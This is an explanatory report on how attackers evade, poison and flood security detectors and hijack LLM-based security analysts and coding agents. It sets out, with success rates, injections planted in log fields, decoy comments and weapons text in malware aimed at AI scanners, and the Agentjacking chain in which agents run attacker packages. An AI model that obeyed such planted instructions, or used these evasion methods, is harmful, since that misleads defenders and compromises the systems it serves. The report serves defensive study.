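Public competitions give some idea of how often an injection succeeds. Damianakis and Psounis examined submissions to two of them, including one in which people attacked an AI email assistant, and found that about 2 percent of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. An attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be:

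1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists one wording may well resist a hundred similar ones, and the 2 percent figure covers attempts by people of very different skill. The calculation still shows why an attacker might send Marlow a hundred versions of the same complaint. But the competitions tested earlier systems, so it doesn't show how well the models on sale in late 2026 would resist them.

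### Attacks on real victims

Most entries in the review by Brodt and colleagues are demonstrations in which researchers attacked their own accounts or test systems, and often told the vendor first. The paper includes one case with a financial loss, from November 2024, when someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000. This was part of a public contest that invited people to try, so Freysa's owners had consented to the attack.

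Matsuoka distinguishes between controlled experiments, flaws in real products, and confirmed attacks on real victims. He also warns against combining experiments on separate steps of an attack and treating the result as an attack that has happened. In these categories, Morris II is a controlled experiment and EchoLeak is a flaw in a real product. The Nx malware prompted AI assistants on real victims' computers, but it started them itself, so it didn't need to trick them into treating someone else's text as an instruction.

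Planted instructions are present on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses, and Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures measure attempts, and an injection does no harm unless an assistant reads and obeys it. But scans of public web pages miss anything that attackers send by email.

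Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were also developing tools to aim indirect injections at AI agents. Such tools would let people with little knowledge of language models attempt these attacks, much as ready-made kits let people with little technical skill set up fake login pages.

An unusually clear case of deliberate prompt injection outside a laboratory involves Alibaba Cloud. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as part of its anti-abuse measures and said in December that it would stop. The prompts alone don't establish that any agent handed over data, but a company whose staff used agents with Alibaba's services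 could have faced an injection attempt from a supplier it trusted.

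## How learned detectors are evaded and poisoned

A learned detector computes a score from measurements and doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't hijack it with a sentence in an email. To fool it, the attacker has to change either what it measures or the data it was trained on.

### From a file to a score

Engineers call the measurements features. For a Windows program, they might include the file's size, the operating system functions it uses, the readable text inside it and how often each byte value occurs. These examples come from EMBER, a public dataset published in 2018. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) describes EMBER as a standard benchmark for research on malware detection.

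The detector released with EMBER uses decision trees, each of which is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Training adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The trees together produce a score between 0 and 1, and Košťál and Jureček set the alarm threshold at 0.871. Other detectors use neural networks, some of which read the file's raw bytes instead of a prepared list of features.

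All of this is static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and measures what it does.

The features of an account's behaviour might be the hour of a login, the country it came from and the number of files opened afterwards. A company usually has few examples of its own accounts being hijacked, so it may use an anomaly detector, which learns only what is normal. A very simple one stores the average μ of some past measurement and its standard deviation σ, a measure of how much it usually varies. For each new value *x* it computes:

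*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

Suppose Marlow Freight's assistant reads 200 customer records on an average day, with a standard deviation of 40. If the SOC sets the alarm at *z* = 3, the assistant triggers it by reading 320 records in a day. An intruder using the assistant to copy the database would trigger the alarm, but so might ordinary work on a busy Monday.

### Why most alarms are false

Three numbers describe how well a detector works:

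- Detection rate = malicious events that raise an alarm ÷ all malicious events
- False-alarm rate = harmless events that raise an alarm ÷ all harmless events
- Precision = malicious events that raise an alarm ÷ all alarms

A vendor can advertise excellent figures for the first two while the third is terrible. Suppose a company records one million events a day, ten of them malicious, and its detector has a detection rate of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. On an average day:

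- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Precision: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 percent

About ten of the 1,010 alarms are real. The general formula, where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of events that are malicious (the base rate), is:

precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Overlooking *p* is known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that because attacks are so rare, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. In the example, catching all ten attacks would hardly change the precision. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001 percent.

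If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, 1,010 alarms take 168 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Course notes from the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection* warn that people may switch off a system that raises too many false alarms.

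Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more attacks. According to Košťál and Jureček, EMBER's creators reported that their original model caught more than 98.2 percent of malware with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent, and more than 92.99 percent with a rate below 0.1 percent. Tightening the false-alarm limit tenfold therefore raised the share of missed malware from just under 2 percent to about 7 percent.

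A higher threshold also makes deliberate evasion easier. If a malicious file scores 0.95 and the threshold is 0.80, the attacker has to lower the score by more than 0.15. With a threshold of 0.90, a little over 0.05 is enough.

### What each attack requires

Attackers can evade a detector, poison it or flood the people who read its alarms. These attacks need different kinds of access.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access needed | Knowledge that helps |
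|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Their own file or behaviour | None to the detector's training data | A copy of the detector, a similar model to practise on, or many chances to test altered files |
| Poisoning | What the detector learns from | A way to add training samples, or control of an account whose activity defines "normal" | Which features the detector uses and how samples get their labels |
| Flooding | The number of false alarms | A way to produce events that the detector examines | What usually sets off an alarm |

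An attacker who alters a file to evade a detector must also keep the file working. An image with a slightly changed pixel is still a picture, but a careless change to a program may stop it from running. Attackers therefore prefer changes that the detector measures but the computer ignores when it runs the file.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian security company Skylight Cyber published a bypass of this kind for CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a neural network. They had analysed the product and found that its model was strongly biased towards one video game. Appending text from the game to a malicious file, without changing the malware's own code, often changed the file's score enough for the product to accept it.

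Skylight's post, quoted by the AI Incident Database, says this worked for the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and for nearly 90 percent of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85 percent, and 50 percent in Cylance's own tests. Cylance objected to Skylight's term "universal bypass", according to SC Media. Even at 50 percent, an attacker with little skill could have disguised much existing malware.

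SC Media traces the bias to Cylance's decision to whitelist some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. If so, Cylance created the weakness while trying to ease the base-rate problem.

Cylance learned of the bypass on 18 July, the day Skylight published it, and sent customers a patch on 21 July. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop this particular text from working, but thought attackers could "almost certainly" still manipulate enough of the remaining features to evade detection. It advised companies to keep other kinds of detection alongside machine learning.

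### Are newer detectors harder to evade?

In 2026, Košťál and Jureček tested evasion with five tools that automatically keep altering malware until a detector accepts it. They ran the tools on two collections of malicious files and kept the best result from any tool. EMBER's 2018 model had caught 18,750 files in the first collection, and 98.35 percent of them got past it after alteration. It had caught 25,204 in the second, and 92.20 percent of those got past it.

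The same tools had little success against a detector trained on EMBER2024, a newer dataset with additional features. Most of the ten leading commercial antivirus products also resisted them, although some less prominent products were easy to fool. Success against the 2018 model is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work against a current product.

Košťál and Jureček didn't check that the altered files still worked. The tools are meant to make only changes that don't break the file, but they have bugs, and a broken file is useless to an attacker. The share of files that both evaded the old model and still worked may therefore have been lower than these percentages.

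Commercial products did much worse in a September 2026 study, *Breaking the Black Box*, in which Yang, Wang and colleagues evaded eleven antivirus products with an average success rate of 83.78 percent. They first tested each product many times to learn which parts of a file its verdict depended on. For 93 percent of the malware samples, fewer than twenty bytes determined the verdict. General-purpose tools that lacked this information were less successful against the same products, which is consistent with Košťál and Jureček's result. Repeated testing made the difference, and anyone who can buy a copy of a product may be able to do it.

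Yang and colleagues also found that this knowledge lasted. They trained a model to imitate each product, and its agreement with the real product fell by only 1.59 percent over seven months.

But the study covered only the products' static scans, and a product might still stop the altered program once it starts to run. Some of the decisive bytes also probably belonged to signatures, which are fixed patterns analysts have taken from known malware, so the study isn't purely about learned detectors.

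*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison of thirty research detectors by training them all on the same data. It measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate into a number between 0 and 1, and rated resistance to increasingly heavy alterations on the same scale.

| Detector | Accuracy on new files from the same period | Accuracy on files from 2019 to 2022 | Resistance to altered files |
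|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees with EMBER's features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, a neural network that reads bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv, another network that reads bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18, a network that treats the file as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

A buyer who looked only at the first column could hardly tell these detectors apart. The decision trees came first of thirty overall, but that doesn't make them safe. Košťál and Jureček, who used more kinds of alteration than the benchmark did, evaded a detector of the same design more than nine times out of ten.

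All the detectors were trained on programs dated 2017 or earlier, and the second column shows how much worse they performed as software changed. Vendors therefore have to keep retraining their detectors, which gives attackers repeated chances to poison the new data.

### Detectors in layers

An attack that evades one model may not evade the whole product, because most products combine several detection methods. Vendors rarely publish the details, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built their own three-stage system in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. It compares each file with signatures, passes it to a static model, and then runs doubtful files in a simulated Windows environment, where another model examines their behaviour.

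The team attacked it with altered versions of 700 malware samples. In the most robust version of the detector, the signatures alone stopped about 75 percent of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them, and about 25 percent when the attacker did. The older technology therefore stopped many of the attacks designed to fool the newer one. But attackers can sometimes learn the signatures, because many products store them on the customer's computer.

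The most robust version was also the slowest, averaging four seconds or more per file, because every harmless program had to go through all three stages. To save time, the other versions let the static model clear any file with a low enough score. The more files it could clear, the more easily an attacker could skip the last stage by fooling the static model alone. In the version that took the least time to train, the behaviour model had learned from only 3,373 examples instead of 67,611 and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

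The researchers did not attack the behaviour model directly, because they found no reliable public tools for doing so. They expect the system would perform worse against such attacks than it did in their tests.

### Poisoning the training data

A detector needs examples of many ordinary programs to recognise harmless software. Security companies get some of these from threat feeds, services where anyone can submit a file and several antivirus products label it. Attackers can submit files too, but they don't control the labels.

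*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, showed how an attacker could work within that limit. The attacker puts a hidden mark, a particular combination of feature values, on harmless programs. These programs are correctly labelled as harmless, but a detector that trains on enough of them learns to treat the mark as a sign of safety. The attacker later puts the same mark on malware. This is a backdoor like those in poisoned language models, with the mark as its trigger.

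The researchers used EMBER's 600,000 labelled training samples, half of them malicious. In the most favourable case for the attacker, the attacker knew the model and its data and could set features freely. A mark made of eight of the 2,351 features was put in 6,000 harmless samples, 1 percent of the training data. The poisoned detector then caught on average less than 3 percent of the marked malware that it would otherwise have recognised. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so routine tests would probably not have revealed the poisoning.

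Weaker attackers did less damage. When the researchers limited the mark to 17 features that their software could change in real Windows programs, the detector still caught about 56 percent of marked malware. Another attacker also lacked the model, had only a fifth of the training data and chose a less conspicuous mark. This attacker reduced detection by about 11 percent with the same share of poisoned files, and by about 40 percent with four times as many.

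Marking a program could also break it. The researchers tried to mark 100 malicious files for each of two detectors, and 61 to 66 percent of the files they managed to mark still behaved maliciously. An attacker with plenty of malware can discard the failures, but one who needs a particular program may find that marking breaks it.

Defences worked well only against conspicuous marks. In some of the tests, one filter removed all 6,000 poisoned samples, along with more than 11,000 harmless ones. Against a mark that imitated common software, it found only 204 of the 6,000, but that mark was also less effective, reducing detection only to 83 percent. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines this trade-off by studying how the values in a mark affect both the attack's success and the chance of discovery.

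Malware altered to fool the products that label training data enters that data as harmless, so a successful evasion can also poison the next version of a detector. In more recent experiments, Košťál and Jureček added altered malware, all labelled harmless, to a new detector's training data, where it made up 0.5 percent of the total. The share of other altered malware that got past the detector rose from 26.1 to 92.8 percent, while the detector's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996. When they labelled the added files correctly, the detector usually became harder to evade. The attack therefore depends on fooling the labelling products, and the 92.8 percent figure is for an attacker who fools them every time.

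*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) simulates a company that retrains its detector on incoming files. With 2.85 percent of the data poisoned and mislabelled, the detection rate fell from 94.7 to 86.0 percent. Part of this loss may come from the detection threshold, which rose from 0.60 to 0.79 after retraining. The detector's overall ability to rank malicious files above harmless ones barely changed. The false-alarm rate also fell, from 3.2 to 0.9 percent, so a defender who checked only false alarms might have thought the detector had improved.

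Dolejš and colleagues also tested a filter that accepts a new file only when three separate models agree on its label. It blocked 95.6 percent of the most heavily altered poison files and kept 84.5 percent of the clean data. But the most damaging files were among the most lightly altered.

In all three experiments, the researchers poisoned detectors they had trained themselves. A vendor's feed may be easier or harder to influence, depending on how many files the vendor accepts from strangers and how carefully it checks them.

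### Shifting what counts as normal

An attacker can poison an anomaly detector without sending any files to its maker. If the detector at Marlow keeps updating its average from recent activity, an intruder who controls the assistant can make it read slightly more records each day, so that no day looks unusual compared with the days just before it. Once the average has risen from 200 to 400, if the standard deviation is unchanged, the alarm goes off at 520 instead of 320. The intruder can then copy 100 extra records a day without triggering it.

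This takes patience and control of an account that the detector already watches, but the intruder needs no access to the detector itself. A fixed baseline would prevent the drift but raise more false alarms as Marlow's business grew.

Researchers have long known about the problem. Severi and colleagues cite work by Kloft and Laskov on mathematical limits to how far an attacker can shift a detector that learns continuously from network traffic. They also describe two early defences. One trains many small models on separate portions of the data and has them vote on what to discard. The other uses statistical methods that a few extreme values can't easily distort.

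### Flooding analysts with false alarms

The third attack wastes analysts' time without changing the detector. In the earlier example, analysts faced about 1,000 false alarms a day. If an attacker caused another 1,000, precision would fall from about 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. The ten real attacks would still raise alarms, but analysts would have to check about twice as many alarms to find them.

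There is less evidence for flooding than for evasion or poisoning. Yang and colleagues altered harmless programs so that real antivirus products flagged them as malicious, which shows that an attacker can produce false alarms on purpose. They didn't measure how a SOC would cope with a flood of them. The three-stage system may be vulnerable to another version of the attack. Altered files that passed its first two stages each spent about eight seconds in the simulated Windows environment, so even failed attacks slowed the system down. Its designers plan to study whether someone could overload it this way.

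A flood of alerts can also lead to evasion and poisoning. Overworked analysts may raise the alert threshold or whitelist whatever keeps triggering alerts, and either change makes evasion easier. If the detector learns from the analysts' decisions, every real attack they dismiss in a hurry becomes a mislabelled training example.

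## False verdicts from language models that read logs and malware

An LLM can relieve an overworked security operations centre by reading alerts and summarising a night's activity in a paragraph. But it may also follow instructions that attackers have planted in what it reads.

### How an attacker's text gets into the evidence

Most prompt injection depends on the victim's assistant opening an email or web page that contains the attacker's text. In a SOC, the organisation's own systems collect that text and deliver it to the model. Suppose someone attacks Marlow Freight's booking website by putting a database command in a search. The website rejects the request, but the web server still records it, because the SOC wants to know about failed attacks too.

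| Part of the record | Who determines it |
|---|---|
| Time of the request | Marlow's server |
| Network address it came from | The network connection, though the attacker may be working through someone else's computer |
| Page and search terms requested | The attacker |
| Browser label, which names the visitor's software | The attacker, whose computer can send any text here |
| Result, such as "rejected" | Marlow's server |

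The server sends the record to the log store, which holds telemetry from all of Marlow's systems. In the morning, someone at the SOC asks the LLM analyst to summarise the night's suspicious activity. Software searches the log store and copies the matching records into the model's context, next to the request. If the attacker put an instruction in the browser label, the model may follow it and report that nothing suspicious happened. The log store still has the full record, but a person who reads only the summary has no reason to check it.

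Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that one request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it. Attackers can also put text in other fields, such as the username in a failed login. Even a request that a firewall has blocked can reach an AI agent, as SC Media reported in August 2026.

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three demonstrations by one of the security company's consultants, each with a different model. He hid instructions in web requests and failed logins, and when the models summarised the records, they gave a false source address. In the third demonstration, the summary also named the wrong computer, so the failed logins seemed to come from the payroll department. An analyst might have searched the payroll computer while the attack continued elsewhere. The consultant tried only a few records and didn't measure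 how often the trick worked.

### Pandey and Bhujang's experiment

Pandey and Bhujang did measure it. They assumed an attacker who has no login and can only send traffic to an organisation's public services. The attacker knows that a language model will read the logs but hasn't seen the model's instructions.

The model was gpt-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive OpenAI model. It had three tasks: to label each record as malicious or benign, to summarise it, and to recommend a response. For each task, the researchers generated 200 synthetic records, 120 of them malicious. These covered attacks such as SQL injection and attempts to log in with stolen passwords. The researchers then added hostile text to one attacker-controlled field in each malicious record. They tried four kinds:

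- **Plain override:** an order to ignore earlier instructions
- **False authority:** a claim that someone senior in the SOC had approved the activity
- **Imitated structure:** formatting that makes the attacker's text look like part of the trusted material around the record
- **Disguised order:** an instruction made to look like encoded data

They tested each kind with no real defence and with three simple ones. The first defence marked where each field began and ended, and told the model not to trust the contents. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The third combined the marked fields with a fixed list of permitted answers. Four kinds of text, four levels of defence and three tasks make 48 conditions.

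Only two kinds of text often led to a benign label, a summary that hid or played down the attack, or advice to do nothing. The table shows the share of malicious records for which they did so.

| Task | Hostile text | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
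| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Plain overrides never produced a benign label, although they corrupted up to 15 percent of summaries and 9 percent of recommendations. Disguised orders failed every time. These failures suggest the model rarely missed an attack unless the hostile text misled it, but they are an imperfect control because a clumsy order in a log may make the record look more suspicious.

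Across all 48 conditions, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6 percent without a defence to 17.3 percent with marked fields, 13.2 percent with the filter and 11.8 percent with fixed answers. These averages include two kinds of text that seldom or never worked, which an attacker would drop. For the two kinds in the table, the average fell from about 51 percent to between 22 and 24 percent with the filter or fixed answers. An attacker who picked the more effective of the two would still have corrupted 38 percent of summaries under fixed answers, the best defence overall.

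Restricting the model to a fixed list of answers made one result worse. With marked fields alone, false authority hid 15 percent of attacks from the labelling task, but adding the list raised this to 33 percent. Each figure has a margin of error of up to about nine percentage points, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Pandey and Bhujang note that the list restricts the model's answer only after the model has read the false claim. That explains why the list might not help, but not why the attacks succeeded about twice as often. They also suggest that a model with few answers to choose from is more easily pushed towards "benign". This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

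### Why summaries fail more often than labels

Without a defence, hostile text corrupted 38 percent of summaries on average, compared with 21 percent of labels. To label a record, the model answers a single question, and an obvious database attack in the record is a strong reason to answer "malicious". To write a summary, the model also has to decide which details matter, what to leave out and how alarming to sound, and hostile text can influence any of these decisions. For example, Marlow's SOC might read that the booking website "handled normal overnight traffic and rejected a few malformed requests", which would hide the attack even though each part of the sentence could be defended.

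Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a label failed only if it was "benign", whereas a summary failed if it omitted the attack, accepted the hostile instruction or reached a benign conclusion. However, summaries did better than labels against false authority, which worked on 49 percent of summaries and 68 percent of labels.

A SOC might try to catch corrupted summaries by searching for those that call a malicious record benign. In the undefended tests, the four kinds of text together corrupted about 182 summaries, but only about eight contained an explicit benign label, so the search would have missed more than 95 percent of them. Pandey and Bhujang counted no such labels for imitated structure, but their example of a summary corrupted this way describes the activity as classified as benign, so their count may be too low. Even if it is, the search would still miss summaries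 that leave out the attack.

### Newer models and real SOCs

The percentages come from one model reading invented records. Real log stores truncate long fields and reformat them, which could break an injection or help it. The model also had no tools, so it couldn't check claims against other records. The attacker couldn't adjust the text after seeing the result.

Results of this kind also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that plain overrides would hide 92 percent of attacks from an undefended classifier, but they hid none from the real model. Pandey and Bhujang's percentages for false authority may be just as inaccurate for the models that SOCs use in late 2026.

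Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested a more realistic arrangement, in which software first searches the logs and gives the model only the records that seem relevant. The hostile text told the model to direct readers to the attacker's email address, and this worked in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1 percent) across five small open models that an organisation can run on its own computers.

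That average combines very different results. When the log collection held only ten records and one of them was hostile, the attack succeeded in about 60 percent of runs. With fifty records, the search retrieved the hostile record every time, and the models ignored it. With a hundred records, the attack never succeeded because the search never retrieved the hostile record, so that result doesn't show that the models resisted it.

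Large collections therefore seem safer, but the project warns against relying on this, because an analyst who investigates an incident narrows the search to a handful of suspicious records, and small companies have few records to begin with. On average, the attacks succeeded 2.4 percent of the time against Phi-3 Mini and 26.4 percent of the time against Qwen 2.5 7B, the lowest and highest rates among the models. The more resistant model isn't necessarily the better analyst, since it may be worse at following instructions, including the SOC's. The test gave the models no warning that the logs might contain hostile text.

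John Seymour of Salesforce tested a company's real system in *Poisoning the SOC*, which he presented at DEF CON 34, a hackers' conference held in Las Vegas in August 2026. He catalogued the attacker-written fields that are preserved in a log store in daily use, then tested whether text in each one reached the AI agents that read from the store and changed what they did. Synthetic logs can't show whether a real log store would cut off an injection before it reached an agent, which would make it harmless.

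Seymour describes four kinds of damage: hidden detections, investigations of false leads, agents that can't finish their analysis, and tool calls chosen by the attacker. He says in his abstract that some of the possible effects are realistic and others only theoretical, but doesn't say which are which. The abstract is good evidence that the problem extends to real SOCs, but it gives no success rates, so it can't show how often an attack on one would succeed.

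At the same conference, Sophena Wilson of Microsoft presented *The Weight of Evidence*, which tested an alert-sorting agent by changing one piece of evidence at a time. Wilson found that a single field under the attacker's control could change the agent's verdict. The agent's reasoning remained coherent, so a supervisor who checked only whether the explanation made sense could approve a false verdict. Wilson is most concerned about alerts that an agent wrongly closes without anyone noticing, whereas a person will at least look at an alert that the agent wrongly escalates.

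### Malware with text for AI scanners

Attackers can also put text for a language model into the malicious file itself, for example in code comments. Programmers write comments to explain the code to other people, and the computer skips them when it runs the program, so an attacker can write anything there without breaking the malware. A language model that inspects the file still reads them. Keeping the malware working is harder when an attacker alters a file to fool a learned detector.

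The earliest known case is FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces it to January 2025. A comment at the top, written for AI readers, falsely described the script as harmless code that did simple arithmetic. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at the security company Cisco Talos found the same comment in nine unrelated scripts by at least four attackers. Copying the two-line comment takes almost no effort, so its spread is weak evidence that it worked.

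Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a second attempt, in a half-finished program called Skynet that someone uploaded to a public malware-scanning site in June 2025. Text inside the program told the model to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the program to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the text. Plain overrides also failed in Pandey and Bhujang's labelling test.

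In 2026, some attackers began trying to stop the analysis altogether. On 8 June, researchers at the security company Socket found malicious Python packages from a campaign called Hades. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* counts 37 package files across 19 projects. The files opened with text telling the model to report the package as clean. They also contained requests about nuclear and biological weapons, which AI vendors train their models to refuse. A model that refused them might never reach the malicious code below. Hades resembles earlier malware by TeamPCP, the group that the FBI blames for the March attack on LiteLLM, but anyone could have reused TeamPCP's code after the group published it in May.

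SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a back door for Apple computers that used 38 fake system messages to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS attributes the back door with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. In August, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reported another weapons decoy, in a script that the security company ESET had found. ESET says a Russia-aligned group used the script to attack a target in Ukraine. ESET also mentions a JavaScript package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before the model reached the malware.

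A refusal helps the attacker only if the organisation treats it as a pass. Suppose Marlow's developers use a scanner that installs a package unless the model flags malware. If the model refuses to read the file, it flags nothing, and the scanner installs the package. Zscaler recommends sending such files for further inspection, in which case the weapons text would trigger a closer check.

### Did the text work?

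The evidence that weapons decoys work is thin. Report's *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026), a news story based on another outlet's article, says that Anthropic's Claude stopped analysing a Hades file during a test, but doesn't establish how often this would happen. Zscaler lists the false "clean" verdict as something researchers observed in Hades, but it describes only the text in the file and names no scanner that returned that verdict. ESET doesn't report that the decoy in Ukraine worked.

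*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis that calls the Hades text a practical trick against careless systems that send a file to a language model first. According to that analysis, signatures, behavioural rules and other conventional methods still work, because the text is a comment and doesn't change the code they examine.

In March 2026, researchers at Cloudflare, which runs websites and small programs for its customers, found a script containing thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, claiming that it was safe. To test whether such notices mislead language models, *Adversarial deception* (Cloudflare, 2026) added similar ones to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and made 18,400 requests to seven models. The models detected 67 percent of the scripts on average without the notices. When the notices were added,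 average detection ranged from 53 to 99 percent, depending on how much of the file they took up. Heavy repetition of the notices often led the models to detect the scripts.

The low figure may exaggerate the effect of the notices. It comes from files in which the notices took up very little space, and these would tend to be large files. The models had trouble with large files anyway, detecting only 12 to 18 percent of the largest ones with or without notices. The high figure doesn't show how many harmless scripts the models would have flagged, because every script in the test was malicious or abusive. A model that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent.

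When there were very many notices, some of the most capable models failed in another way, by refusing to answer or returning garbled text that an automatic system couldn't use. Cloudflare considers this a serious risk, because a scanner that needs a clear verdict before it blocks anything may then do nothing.

Fetterman's team has the broadest evidence from real malware, with 84 samples from four families collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In its tests, the most effective techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 percent of runs. That success rate would be low for an attacker who depended on the text, but adding it takes almost no effort, and the rest of the malware works the same if the text fails. None of these investigations identifies an organisation that let malware in because of such text.

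Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect the text, because it has to be in plain language for a model to follow it. A scanner could easily find the nine copies of FRUITSHELL's comment, but a new wording is harder to find. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, false claims of authority corrupted 35 percent of the summaries even though the filter replaced phrases that looked like injections.

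## Security alerts that become commands to an AI agent

The LLM analyst that Pandey and Bhujang tested had no tools, so hostile text in a log could at most mislead the people who relied on the model's verdict. Companies are now also letting such models fix the problems they find, which means the same text can lead a model to change the company's own systems.

Suppose Marlow Freight's SOC lets its LLM analyst edit the company's DNS records, which specify the computers that handle Marlow's website and email. When the analyst could only write summaries, an attacker had to find another way into Marlow, and planted text only helped hide the intrusion. Now that the analyst can edit the records, planted text can be enough for the whole attack. The attacker may only have to send one request containing the text, which Marlow's firewall correctly blocks and logs. If the analyst reads the log, follows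 the planted instructions and changes the records, customers' emails to Marlow start going to the attacker's computer.

People also have less time to correct the mistake. They can check a summary they doubt against the original log, but a changed DNS record takes effect whether or not anyone checks the analyst's work.

On Marlow's access graph, any stranger who can cause a log entry now has a path to everything the analyst can change, which makes the analyst a confused deputy. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network and IT operations, says that tickets, written procedures and similar records "must not directly authorise privileged actions". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises experiments in which misleading telemetry led AI agents to compromise the computer clusters they were managing.

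### Agentjacking

Tenet Security, an Israeli startup, demonstrated such an attack on coding agents in June 2026. Its *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) calls this Agentjacking. The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps for developers to fix. Many of these reports come from visitors' browsers, so a website that uses Sentry contains a public key for sending them. Sentry considers the key safe to publish because the key only allows people to add reports.

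| Step | Why nothing prevents it |
|---|---|
| An attacker copies the key from a company's website | Visitors' browsers need the key, so it has to be public |
| The attacker sends Sentry a fake error report that recommends a repair | Sentry accepts reports from anyone who has the key |
| A developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors | This is ordinary work |
| The agent fetches the report through Sentry's connector | The developer has approved the connector |
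| The agent downloads and runs a software package as the repair | The agent may install packages and run commands |
| The package collects passwords and keys and sends them to the attacker | It runs with the developer's permissions |

Tenet used a harmless package for its tests. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the attack succeeded 85 percent of the time in controlled tests against three popular coding agents: Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

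Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with exposed Sentry keys, but this is a poor estimate of how many were vulnerable, because the attack also needs a coding agent that reads Sentry's reports and is allowed to run commands. The number of organisations where AI assistants ran Tenet's package is a better indication. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports more than 100, including a technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet describes this as controlled testing, but Hackread doesn't say whether the organisations had agreed to take part.

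The agents ran the package even when Tenet had told them to treat text from outside tools as untrusted. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, suggested to TechSpective (2026) that an agent that finds a plausible problem and a plausible repair treats the repair as the result of its own investigation, so the warning about outside text never seems to apply. The tests don't establish that this was why the warning failed.

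Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June and published it six days later. Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible". It added a filter for the text Tenet had used, but a reworded error report could get past the filter. Sentry has a point, though, because it can't require a login from every visitor whose browser reports an error, and it can't see what a customer's agent does with a report.

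Sternberg accepts that Sentry can't solve this alone. He says Anthropic can't either, because it doesn't know enough about each customer's business to tell a legitimate package from a malicious one. He compares the situation to the early days of cloud computing, when providers and customers took years to agree on who had to secure what.

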